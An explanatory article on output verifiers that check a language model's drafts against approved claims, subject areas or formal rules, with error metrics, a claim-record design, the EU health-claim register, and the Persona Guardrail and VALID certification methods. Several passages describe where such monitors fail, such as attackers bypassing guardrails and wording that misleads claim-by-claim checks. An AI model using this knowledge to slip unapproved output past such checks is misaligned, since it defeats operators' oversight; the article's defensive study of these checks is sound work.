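# Checking a language model's output with a separate verifier: approved subjects, certified claims, and whether to block, flag or rewrite

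## What an output verifier is and how its errors are counted

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies use such models to answer customers and staff, but a model can give a fluent, confident answer about a rule the company never made. An output verifier is a second component that compares the model's draft with material that somebody in charge has approved, and holds back whatever goes beyond that material before the customer sees it. It does not determine whether the draft is true. Engineers often call such components "guardrails", a broader term that also covers filters for abusive language and for attempts to trick the model.

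### One refund question

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Air Canada did not allow this, and the reply linked to the airline's own bereavement travel page, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt flew, applied, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but they never agreed on a refund.

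The facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The case is evidence about who may have to pay when an automated answer departs from company policy, but not about language models in particular, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

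Now suppose an airline gives the same job to a language model and has a verifier check its replies. A customer writes that a relative has died and asks whether they can fly tomorrow and claim the bereavement fare afterwards. The language model, here called the generator, drafts a reply saying that the airline has a bereavement fare, that the customer can send in the form after the trip, and that the refund will reach their card within two weeks.

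That short reply contains several claims, which are statements a reader can check individually: the airline has a bereavement fare, it accepts applications after travel, and refunds arrive within two weeks. An answer's belief state is the set of claims it commits its speaker to. The term describes the answer's content and implies nothing about a mind behind it.

The verifier compares these claims with the certified set, meaning the subjects, sources, claims or rules that a responsible person or body has approved for use in answers. In this invented example, the fares department has approved only the bereavement page. The first claim gets the verdict "supported" because the page mentions the fare. The second is "contradicted" because the page excludes applications after travel. The third is "not covered" because the page has no information on how long refunds take.

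The system then takes an action, which can be to deliver, block, flag or rewrite the draft, have the generator write a new one, or transfer the customer to a person. Each action has its own drawbacks. One supported claim is not enough for this draft to pass. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a verifier that works the same way. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the overall result for a text is the worst result that any of its claims received.

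The barest version of the arrangement fits on one line. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a supervising model that reads a candidate output y, and a guardrail G that acts on its decision:

G(y) = y if the supervising model accepts y, and ∅ (nothing) otherwise.

The formula combines the verdict and the action, but real products can separate them. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes topic filters as binary gates that block or allow, while checks against written rules run in "detect mode" and only return findings. The airline needs its own code to act on those findings, and without it the check doesn't stop any output.

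A verifier can also check actions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a verifier for software agents that book flights and send payment requests. It reads the whole conversation, compares each proposed change with the written company policy, and either allows the change or blocks it with a message naming the missing step, such as confirming the customer's identity before a refund.

Developers use a separate verifier because language models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). A separate verifier only partly solves the problem, because two models can make the same mistakes. Another remedy is to append the word "Wait", which *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports cuts the blind spot by 89.3%.

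### Permission or exclusion

The verifier in the example uses an allowlist, so it passes only what somebody has approved. A blocklist passes everything except what somebody has listed. With a blocklist, the airline's staff would have written down the false statements they were worried about, perhaps that every ticket is refundable or that pets fly free. If nobody had thought to add a 90-day window for bereavement claims after travel, the draft would have gone out. The allowlist stops the draft even if nobody foresaw the error, because no approved text supports the claim.

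A long-standing principle in computer security is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, included it in a set of design principles they published in 1975, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces for a university course in *Principles*. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed, whereas the same sort of mistake in a mechanism that excludes lets something through, which may never be noticed in normal use.

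The argument also applies to language models, but it is weaker there in two ways. First, matching is less reliable. NIST, the American standards institute, describes a *whitelist* (the older word for an allowlist) as a list of discrete entities, such as hosts or applications. A computer can look up a host by its exact name, but a claim can be worded in many ways, so the verifier has to judge whether a sentence matches something on the list. If it judges wrongly, an unapproved claim can get through even an allowlist. Second, wrong refusals are easier to miss. A programmer who cannot open a file will complain, but a customer who gets "I can't help with that" in reply to a reasonable question may just close the window, and the wrong refusal then goes unnoticed, just as a wrong approval does.

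*Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares five set-ups on the same test conversations to measure whether a blocklist adds anything to an allowlist. A model first judges each turn with only a general description of the agent, then with a list of permitted intents, then with the same list after one round of corrections based on its wrong approvals and wrong blocks. The other two set-ups use a blocklist alone and both lists together. The correction round reflects an expectation that the first draft of an allowlist will make both kinds of error.

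### Why "not covered" is a verdict of its own

The three verdicts have an exact form. Write K for the certified set together with the facts that the customer has supplied, c for a claim, and K ⊨ c for "K entails c", which means that if everything in K is true then c must be true as well. Provided K does not contradict itself:

- c is supported if K ⊨ c
- c is contradicted if K ⊨ not-c
- c is not covered if K entails neither

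Researchers used the same three categories before the current generation of chatbots. For *FEVER* (2018), a collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers against Wikipedia, annotators labelled each claim SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO. They were told to set aside their own knowledge and ask whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim.

A verifier needs three verdicts, "supported", "contradicted" and "not covered", because merging the third into either of the others causes errors. If "not covered" counts as "supported", the verifier stops only claims that the approved text contradicts. It is then a blocklist again, and the two-week refund promise reaches the customer. If "not covered" counts as "contradicted", the verifier stops the promise, but the verdict is wrong because the approved text doesn't contradict it. Software that repairs drafts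 by reversing contradicted claims would then tell the customer that refunds do *not* arrive within two weeks, which the approved text doesn't support either.

AWS uses separate labels for problems that need different remedies. SATISFIABLE marks a claim that is consistent with the rules but does not follow from them, usually because a condition is missing. AWS suggests adding the condition, asking the user about it, or delivering the answer with a caveat. NO_TRANSLATIONS marks text that the system could not express in the policy's vocabulary. Asking the user will not help in that case, so someone has to extend the policy or decide that the subject does not belong in it.

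A claim marked "supported" may still be false. If the fares department approved last year's page, the verifier will pass last year's rules. Many true claims are also not covered, such as that Toronto is in Ontario. In an example from AWS, a student's claim "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might be judged valid if the policy has rules about doctor's notes but no variable for whether a note is genuine, because the word "fake" is never translated into logic. AWS therefore tells its customers to treat any untranslated part of an answer as a warning.

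A similar point arises in the Moffatt decision. Air Canada argued that the correct information was on its bereavement page, and the tribunal observed that the airline had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot. With a certified set, a named person at the company has decided that the page takes precedence over the chatbot. That makes the page authoritative for the system, but someone still has to make sure it is correct.

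### Counting the errors

Counting a verifier's errors requires only two groups of answers, supported and unsupported. An answer is supported if all its claims follow from the certified set. It is unsupported if any claim contradicts the set or goes beyond it. The correct label usually comes from a careful human reader, and a verifier decision that disagrees with it counts as an error.

A wrong approval is an unsupported answer that the verifier lets through, and the wrong approval rate is the share of all unsupported answers that it lets through. A wrong rejection is a supported answer that the verifier stops, and the wrong rejection rate is the share of all supported answers that it stops. Recall is one minus the wrong rejection rate, or the share of supported answers that the verifier lets through. Some writers instead use recall for the share of unsupported answers caught, so a reported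 recall could mean either. Precision is the share of approved answers that are supported.

The last measure, soundness, comes from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, mainly researchers at AWS. The paper defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Its motivating example is an airline chatbot that wrongly promises a refund.

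Take 10,000 draft answers, of which 500 are unsupported. The verifier passes 10% of the unsupported ones and stops 5% of the supported ones.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 9,025 | 50 | 9,075 |
| Stopped | 475 | 450 | 925 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval rate | 50 / 500 | 10% |
| Wrong rejection rate | 475 / 9,500 | 5% |
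| Recall | 9,025 / 9,500 | 95% |
| Precision | 9,025 / 9,075 | 99.45% |
| Soundness | 1 − 50 / 10,000 | 99.5% |

Without the verifier, 5% of the answers customers read would be unsupported. With it, 50 of the 9,075 answers they read are unsupported, which is 0.55%, or about a ninth of the rate without it. But the verifier also stops 475 good answers, 51% of the 925 it stops.

How can a verifier that stops only one good answer in twenty be wrong about half the time when it stops something? Because good answers outnumber bad ones nineteen to one, and a small share of a large group can match a large share of a small one. If u is the proportion of drafts that are unsupported, a the wrong approval rate and r the wrong rejection rate, then the share of good answers among those stopped is

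r(1 − u) / [ r(1 − u) + (1 − a)u ].

The same verifier would be wrong in 18% of its stops if u were 20%, and in 85% of them if u were 1%. So if a company buys a better generator and keeps its verifier, a larger share of the verifier's stops will be wrong, even though neither of its error rates has changed. Staff who review the stopped answers may well conclude that the verifier is broken.

Soundness has a different weakness, because a verifier can score well on it without checking anything. A verifier that approves nothing makes no wrong approvals, so its soundness is 1 − 0/10,000, or 100%, but its recall is zero and no customer ever gets an answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", and they report recall beside it for that reason. The opposite extreme, a verifier that approves everything, is less often discussed. It has perfect recall, and its soundness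 in the example is 95%. If only 1% of drafts were unsupported, its soundness would be 99%, which is the target An and colleagues set. A soundness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the drafts was unsupported.

An and colleagues' own test included enough bad answers to make soundness informative. Of 1,689 decisions, 558 concerned answers that should have failed, so approving everything would have given a soundness of only 67%. Their system reached 99.4%, with 10 wrong approvals. But it approved just 169 of the 1,131 good answers, a recall of 14.9%. Because it approved so few, those 10 mistakes made up 5.6% of its approvals, for a precision of 94.4%. An and colleagues defend soundness over precision because their customers run chatbots across thousands of daily interactions and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is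 a fair question for the operator, but a person reading an approved answer would rather know the precision.

The worked example uses a hypothetical verifier that passes 95% of good answers and only 10% of bad ones. No method in that comparison came close to this. The method with the highest recall, 87.6%, also passed 49.1% of the unsupported answers. Among the methods that kept wrong approvals under 10%, the best recall was 55%.

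## Deciding what the model is allowed to assert

In the airline example, the certified set was a single web page approved by the fares department. A certified set can also be a subject area represented by sample texts, a list of accepted sources, a store of approved claims, or a set of formal rules. Its form determines which errors the verifier can catch.

Staff define a subject area by collecting sample texts, such as past questions about fares with good replies, and the verifier passes drafts that resemble them. This keeps the chatbot away from tax advice and football, but it doesn't catch a false promise about refunds, because the wording is almost the same as in a true one.

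With a list of accepted sources, somebody approves whole documents and the verifier searches them for support. This excludes claims that no approved document supports, and it takes little work because the airline has already written the documents. But whoever approves a forty-page document approves every sentence in it, including any that are years out of date.

A person approves each statement in a store of approved claims individually, so an outdated paragraph can't get in with the rest of its page. But the store will have no record for many reasonable questions, and the verifier will then block true answers as well as false ones.

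Formal rules state conditions in defined variables, for example "if the ticket is a Saver ticket and the airline has not cancelled the flight, no refund is due". Software can use them to work out the answer for a customer whose case nobody has written up. But translating a policy document into logic introduces errors, and the rules cannot exclude a false claim about something that has no variable, like the fake doctor's note.

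An operator can combine these forms, for instance by screening drafts by subject and then checking their claims. The claim store takes the most work, but it requires people to settle questions they could put off with the other forms.

### Writing a claim record

Suppose the airline's policy reads: "Unused tickets are fully refundable within 30 days of purchase. Saver tickets are not refundable unless we cancel the flight." The rule and its exception belong in one record. If an employee copied them into the store as two separate claims, the claims would contradict each other about a Saver ticket bought 12 days ago.

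| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An unused ticket is fully refundable if the customer asks within 30 days of purchase |
| Exception | A Saver ticket is fully refundable if the airline cancels the flight, and otherwise not refundable |
| Evidence | Fare rules, version 12, section 4.2 |
| Scope | Tickets bought directly from the airline since 1 March 2026 |
| Condition of use | Mention the exception unless the customer's fare type is known |
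| Approver | Head of refunds |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or the day the fare rules change |
| Conflicts | Replaces an older record that gave customers 60 days |

The employee first writes the claim as one statement that a reader can check, then attaches the exact passage that supports it and adds the scope and conditions. The approver should have authority over refunds, which the team that runs the chatbot probably lacks. The record leaves the certified set after its expiry date, so if it is forgotten, the chatbot refuses to answer instead of making a wrong promise. Last, the employee searches for conflicting records, and the approver decides which one to keep.

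In symbols, let S mean that the ticket is a Saver ticket, U that it is unused, d the days since purchase, X that the airline has cancelled the flight, and R that a full refund is due. For tickets within the record's scope:

- if not S, and U, and d ≤ 30, then R
- if S and X, then R
- if S and not X, then not R

A draft that tells the customer "you can have a full refund" then gets a different verdict depending on the facts.

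| Customer's ticket | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Standard, unused, bought 12 days ago | supported |
| Saver, bought 12 days ago, flight not cancelled | contradicted |
| Saver, flight cancelled by the airline | supported |
| Standard, unused, bought 40 days ago | not covered |
| Unused, bought 12 days ago, fare type unknown | not covered |

The 40-day case exposes a gap in the policy. The policy does not state that refunds end after 30 days, although most readers take "within 30 days" to mean this. The head of refunds has to decide whether later refunds are allowed, including when the airline cancels a Standard customer's flight on day 40, and add the answer to the record.

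Experimental evidence suggests that the scope and conflict fields are worth the effort. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six freely downloadable language models 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what a US state's minimum wage was on a given date. For the questions each model answered correctly unaided, the researchers then showed it a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity. The models switched to the wrong answer suggested by that statement in 29.3% of cases, but in only 0.9% when the statement that did apply appeared beside it. False statements about the right year or place misled the models in 21.0% of cases even beside the correct statement, and in 38.1% when the false statement came first.

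In a claim store, then, a record about some other fare does little harm if the right record is there too, and much more if it is missing. A superseded record, like the one with the 60-day limit, does harm either way, so the approver should retire it rather than keep both. A model may not follow a written scope. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly, the models identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope statements, although every statement included its scope. It is safer to have ordinary code compare fare types and dates. The models were small, had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and were answering questions rather than checking drafts, so a current verifier may well do better.

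A record can also limit how strongly an answer words a claim. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates medical studies and writes them up, passes a sentence only if its wording fits the level of support for it. A report therefore cannot use causal language when the evidence is only descriptive.

### The EU register of health claims

Food companies in the European Union have worked with a certified set of this kind since 2012. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) prohibits any claim that a food benefits health unless the claim is on an official list. To get a new claim added, a company applies through a national authority and submits its studies, proposed wording and any conditions of use. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then assesses whether the data support that wording and whether an average consumer would understand it. EFSA publishes its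 opinion, and the public has 30 days to comment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then decides and must explain any departure from EFSA's opinion.

For example, the German company Alzchem Trostberg applied to use the claim "Daily creatine supplementation can contribute to improved cognitive function". According to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/1118* (2026), EFSA concluded in November 2024 that the data did not establish cause and effect. Nobody commented, and the Commission refused the claim in May 2026. EFSA did not find that creatine has no effect on cognition. A verifier would classify the claim as "not covered", which is enough under an allowlist to keep it off the label.

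Each listed claim has a record much like the airline's. The European Commission's *EU Register on nutrition and health claims* (2013) lists the claim "Barley grain fibre contributes to an increase in faecal bulk" as permitted, but only on foods that meet the legal definition of high fibre. The entry gives the EFSA opinion and the regulation behind it. The register also lists refused claims with the reasons, so that later applicants can see what failed. Authorisations do not expire, but EFSA can review a claim at any time, and the Commission can then change, suspend or revoke its authorisation. Authorisation does not reduce a company's legal liability for the food, and an airline should not expect its own approved records to reduce its liability either.

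The EU's list of permitted claims changes slowly. Member states submitted more than 44,000 claims in 2008, and the Commission has amended the list only 16 times since 2012, according to DairyReporter's *How functional food claims are regulated* (2025). The latest addition, on green kiwifruit and bowel function, took five years, according to the law firm Altius in *Two kiwis a day to chase constipation away* (2025).

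Claims about plant extracts have fared worst. The authorities suspended their assessment in 2012 with 2,078 claims on hold, and companies disputed whether they could use these in the meantime. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advertising using health claims relating to botanical substances is currently prohibited* (2025) summarises the ruling on Novel Nutriology, which had advertised saffron and melon extracts as improving mood. The court held that such claims are prohibited until the Commission has examined and listed them, unless a transitional rule applies. Parziale (2025), in *Health Claims on Botanical Substances Prohibited Pending Commission Evaluation*, notes that the ban holds despite the length of the suspension. Some of the 2,078 claims may be true, but companies generally cannot make them because the assessment is unfinished.

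A claim on the register is acceptable only under certain conditions. *The Prevalence and Compliance of Health Claims on Food Supplements* (2026) compared 2,604 claims on supplements from two Dublin shops and their websites with the register. In the shops, 80.7% of the claims were authorised, but only 58.7% met all the requirements, which include the conditions of use and mandatory statements on the label. Online, the figures were 75.6% and 48.8%. A verifier that only checked whether each sentence was on the register would have passed many of the offending labels. Requiring the exact wording would be too strict. About a third of the claims used it, but FSAI, Ireland's food safety regulator, allows slight variation if the claim stays close to the authorised text.

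### Three gates that check form

EFSA's assessors read the studies behind a claim, but software can more easily check that a claim has a record at all. *CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026) presents a system that does this for documents written with language models. Each claim must pass three gates. The vocabulary gate rejects a claim that uses terms the project has not defined. The evidence gate rejects a claim that cites nothing in the project's ledger, a record that people can add to but not delete from. The scope gate rejects a claim whose evidence lies outside a period declared in advance.

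Hadley acknowledges that the gates check whether these things are present, not whether they are correct, much as a compiler accepts a well-formed program that computes the wrong answer. He describes how an author can pass each gate without meeting its purpose, by defining a term circularly, adding an invented finding to the ledger and citing it, or choosing the period that makes the claim look strongest.

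He also tested whether passing the gates was related to reliability. He used φ, a correlation that equals 1 when a gate's decisions match the labels perfectly and 0 when they carry no information about them. On 480 synthetic texts the gates scored −0.01. The test used a balanced two-by-two design. If that means well-anchored texts were equally likely to be sound or unsound, a gate that checks only anchoring had to score about zero, so the result is less informative than it looks. It does confirm that the gates do no more than they are described as doing.

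One alternative, having a strong language model judge the prose, scored 0.87 on general subjects but 0.02 on *CANONIC*'s own specialised subject, where it could not distinguish real content from invented content. Another, checking whether stored evidence entails the claim, scored 0.41 on the specialised subject. But when Hadley removed each tested claim from the evidence, as a fair test requires, this check wrongly rejected 72% of the true claims because nothing else in the collection supported them. The test used only 124 texts and a single collection.

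Hadley concludes that software should organize the evidence and leave the verdict to experts. For the airline, the gates could confirm that the refund record has an evidence entry and an expiry date, but the head of refunds would still have to read section 4.2.

### Approved claims in combination

Even if an expert has read every record in a set K, nobody has read every combination of them. The verdict "supported" covers every claim that follows from K, including claims the approvers have never seen. Logicians call this set of claims the closure of K, written Cn(K) = {c : K ⊨ c}.

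Suppose the sales department approves the claim "customers can exchange a Saver ticket for a Standard ticket". Together with the refund rule, this implies that a Saver customer can get their money back by exchanging the ticket and then returning it. A verifier would mark that conclusion "supported", although the airline never meant to allow it. True premises cannot entail a false conclusion, so one of the approved claims must be false as written. Here it is the refund rule, which needs a further exception for exchanged tickets. The refunds department had no reason to think of this exception, because another department wrote the exchange rule.

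Two true claims can also mislead when they appear together. An airline might approve the sentence "We offer a bereavement fare" and, for baggage claims, "You can send us your form after your trip." A grieving customer who reads one after the other will think they can apply for the bereavement fare after travelling, which is the mistake Air Canada's chatbot made. The two sentences do not strictly entail that claim, so a verifier that checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. EU food law is broader, covering any message that "states, suggests or implies" a health benefit.

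Approved claims can also contradict each other as a group even when every pair is compatible. Suppose the approved claims say that the airline refunds every cancelled flight, that it refunds only to the card that paid, and that it cannot refund to a closed card. If a customer's flight is cancelled and the card they paid with is closed, the three claims cannot all hold. Comparing records in pairs would never find this conflict. A store of 200 records has 19,900 pairs but more than 1.3 million triples, and larger groups can conflict as well. If K is inconsistent, every claim follows from it in standard logic, and the three verdicts become meaningless.

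Small chances of error add up in the same way. If each record has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then an answer that uses ten of them is entirely right about 90% of the time, and a store of 300 records has no errors about 5% of the time. The philosopher David Makinson pointed out in 1965 that a careful author has good reason to believe every sentence in a book and also to believe that the book contains a mistake.

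In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) measured how poorly claim-by-claim checking detects true statements arranged to mislead. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model retell the same events in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If the outing is described first, it seems to have provoked the violence. The score was the chance that a checker rates an honest summary above a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each, scored 50.5%. The same underlying model scored 64.2% when it read the whole text, the best result among existing methods. Newer models may read whole texts better, but checking single facts more accurately will not help when every fact is true.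 The researchers gained over 8% on earlier fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events.

True claims can mislead in ways other than their order. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) found that language models can combine true facts about different people with the same name into a single false biography, and that existing measures rate such biographies too highly. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the problem is in what the text leaves out. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a test on news previews, standard models missed many misleading omissions, while models that reason step by step caught more of them but raised more false alarms. *RCMN* (2026) likewise found that models struggle to identify how a message misleads when the answer depends on information the message omits.

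One partial remedy is to approve some claims only when specified information accompanies them. EU law requires a food with a health claim to carry a statement about a varied diet and to give the quantity needed for the effect, and a general claim about good health must appear with a specific authorised one. The airline's condition that an answer must mention the Saver exception works the same way. Such conditions only cover omissions that somebody foresaw, so the verifier also needs to check the answer's belief state as a whole.

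### Who certifies a contested claim

The airline is the natural authority on its refund rules because it makes them. But approving a claim about health or history doesn't make it true, and people disagree about who should approve such claims.

One candidate is the operator, who may have to pay for mistakes, as Air Canada did. But operators also have something to sell, and few people would want a creatine manufacturer to certify what creatine does. Hadley admits to a similar problem in his own project, where the same party wrote the content, supplied the evidence and built the checks. He wants domain experts to give the verdict. In the EU, EFSA's scientists assess the evidence, but the Commission decides, and it may weigh "other legitimate factors" besides the science. In *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012), it refused some claims because no condition or warning would have stopped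 them from confusing consumers. A member state with serious doubts about a listed claim can also suspend it temporarily on its own territory.

A company that builds a certified set could copy this division of labour without the bureaucracy. One person would judge the evidence, and another would decide what the chatbot may say but would have to give written reasons for overruling the first. People would still disagree, but it would be clear whether they disagreed about facts or policy.

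Another option is to certify the state of the evidence and how far experts agree, and to leave the disputed answer uncertified. People who disagree about whether creatine sharpens the mind can still agree that EFSA reviewed the studies in 2024 and did not find that cause and effect had been established. The chatbot can then answer a question that a plain allowlist would make it refuse. Such a record is also easier to update. Some conspiracy claims that officials dismissed were later confirmed, and a dated account of the evidence would have needed only an addition instead of the retraction that a flat denial required.

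The objections to this are serious. Somebody still has to choose whose agreement counts, so the dispute over authority remains. A customer who wants a plain answer may get a literature review. Attribution can also convey the claim it was meant to avoid asserting. "Dr Smith says creatine improves memory" is true if Dr Smith says so, but it promotes creatine as effectively as the direct claim would. The European Parliament and Council anticipated this problem and banned health claims that refer to the recommendations of individual doctors. A store that certifies evidence needs a similar rule, with a fixed list of the bodies whose findings an answer may report and a requirement to mention the ones that disagree.

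## Keeping answers inside an approved subject area

A subject area is the quickest certified set to put together. The airline can decide in an afternoon that its chatbot should discuss flights, fares and baggage. The verifier then judges whether each draft belongs to the subject. It can measure how closely the draft resembles approved text, use a classifier that works from a written description of the subject, or compare the probabilities that two language models assign to the draft. Comparing probabilities provides a mathematical limit that holds whatever the customer types, although the limit covers less than it first appears to.

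### Similarity to approved text

The simplest method uses an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two passages, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that represent two passages. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the passages have little in common. The operator picks a cut-off, and the verifier stops any draft that scores below it.

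*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that works this way. Its certified set is three European technical specifications, one of them 701 pages long. When an engineer asks a question, the system retrieves the passages that seem most relevant, usually three. It refuses the question if the average similarity between the question and these passages is below 0.3. Otherwise, a small language model answers from the passages, and the system withholds the answer if its average similarity to them is below 0.5. The first check also catches failed searches, because even a sensible question scores low when the retrieved passages match it badly.

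Averaging the similarity scores can block a correct answer. Suppose the answer comes entirely from one passage, with a similarity of 0.8, and the other two passages are about something else and score 0.3 each. The average is 0.47, so the verifier withholds the answer. Using the highest score instead would let it through, but would also pass a wrong answer that resembles one passage.

The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 won't suit every system, because embedding models differ in how they spread their scores. Russo and colleagues chose theirs after a testing phase, but the five people who tried the first release still got the refusal message unnecessarily. The developers changed the search method and the generator's instructions for the second release, and the testers noticed an improvement. This suggests at least some of the wrong refusals came from poor search results rather than a badly chosen cut-off.

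As with any filter for subject area, even a well-chosen cut-off lets through a false promise that is worded like a true one.

### A classifier with a list of permitted functions

An operator can instead describe the subject in words and have a language model compare each message with the description. *Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing agents. Uber's engineers also tried embedding similarity, but it required a separate store of examples for every agent and worked poorly on requests unlike the examples. A classifier trained on examples did well for the agents in its training data but worse for new ones. The engineers settled on a general language model that receives a list of permitted functions with each message and outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". When an agent gets a new function, someone edits the list instead of retraining the model.

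The engineers built a test collection of 2,180 messages for four imaginary agents that handle office documents, workplace chat, banking and travel. The hardest off-subject messages are competent requests meant for a different agent, such as a flight booking sent to the bank. On messages with a single purpose, the five set-ups gave these results:

| Set-up | Off-subject messages caught | Attacks caught | Wrong approval rate | Wrong rejection rate |
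|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description only | 57.3% | 92.6% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted functions | 83.3% | 96.8% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after corrections | 93.5% | 97.0% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 14.5% | 87.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Corrected list and blocklist | 96.8% | 99.2% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

All five set-ups caught most of the open attacks but differed mainly on the off-subject messages. The blocklist caught only 14.5% of those, which supports the argument for listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. However, the test's labels come from the same list of permitted functions that the classifier reads, which favours the set-ups that use the list.

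*Persona Guardrail* recommends the corrected list without the blocklist, because adding the blocklist lowers overall accuracy from 95.9% to 94.9%. Those figures come from a test set in which about half of the messages are bad. If only 500 of 10,000 messages are bad, as in the earlier worked example, the blocklist stops about 13 more bad messages and 437 more good ones, or about 32 good messages for each extra bad one. A bank might accept that for money transfers, but an airline answering questions about baggage probably wouldn't.

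These rates combine customers' requests with agents' answers, so they are not the error rates of an output verifier alone. Uber's own figures for live traffic are below 1% for wrong rejections and below 2% for wrong approvals. The classifier also blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a proper request with an improper one, so a customer who sends both together usually gets no answer to either.

The check delays every request and every answer, so Uber wanted it to take less than a tenth of a second, which limited the choice of model. The smallest model they tried was the fastest, but it blocked between a third and a half of legitimate messages. The model they chose approved at least 99% of legitimate messages, but it let through 15% of a set of generic attacks, more than any other model they tried.

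### VALID and its guide model

Test results like these cover only the messages that somebody thought to try. An attacker can keep searching for others, and people have bypassed many guardrails soon after their release. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a limit they could prove for every possible prompt. They call such a limit a certificate, which is unrelated to a person's approval of a claim. Their method is called VALID.

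VALID needs two language models, a generator, L, which can be any capable general model, and a much smaller guide model, G. The operator trains G from scratch, using only text from the approved subject. The airline would train its guide on replies about fares and baggage. Customers never see the guide's output, which would be poor, but the verifier uses the guide to measure what ordinary text on the subject looks like.

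A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. L(y|x) is the probability that the generator produces answer y to prompt x, and G(y) is the probability that the guide produces y without a prompt. A reply about baggage is reasonably likely under both models. A plan for tax fraud may become likely under L if an attacker finds the right prompt, but it stays very unlikely under G because the guide's training text contained nothing similar.

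The procedure has four steps:

1. The generator drafts an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The verifier delivers y if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a number that the operator sets.
3. If y fails, the verifier discards it and the generator tries again, up to T drafts in all.
4. If every draft fails, the customer gets the reply "Abstained".

The generator may give each token, on average, up to 2ᵏ times the probability that the guide gives it. Raising k lets more answers through, both good and bad.

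The limit depends on the length N because the ratio of the two probabilities changes with length. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the generator gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic text and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio therefore doubles with every on-topic token and grows tenfold with every off-topic one. A fixed limit of one million would reject on-topic texts of 20 tokens or more and pass off-topic texts of six or fewer.

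The certificate states that, for every prompt x,

P(the system delivers y, given x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The proof starts with a single attempt, on which the system can deliver y only if the generator drafts it and it passes the test. If y fails the test for this prompt, the probability of delivery is zero. If y passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), by the definition of the test. The probability of delivering y is therefore at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on each attempt, and at most T times that over T attempts. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt x, so an attacker can't change it by rewording the prompt.

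For the same two texts, with N = 20, k = 2 and T = 1, the generator may give each token up to four times the guide's probability.

| | Off-topic answer | On-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token under L | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token under G | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Ratio per token (at most 4 to pass) | 10 | 2 |
| Verifier's decision | reject | deliver |
| Whole answer under L | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
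| Whole answer under G | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Certificate for any prompt | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

With this prompt, the off-topic answer cannot reach the customer. The certificate covers all the other prompts an attacker might try. For the on-topic answer, the certificate is a million times larger than the probability under L, so it doesn't restrict anything.

The limit for the off-topic answer is above zero because an attacker might still get the answer past the test, but only with a prompt that makes the generator less likely to write it. If the generator gave each token a probability of 0.04, the ratio would be exactly four and the answer would pass, but its probability would be 0.04²⁰, which is the certified 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "The cow drinks milk". If it fails the test after the question "What does a cow drink?", it will also fail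 after an instruction to repeat the sentence, because the instruction makes the generator more likely to write it. It might pass after "Which animal drinks milk?", because the generator could give many other answers, which makes this one less likely.

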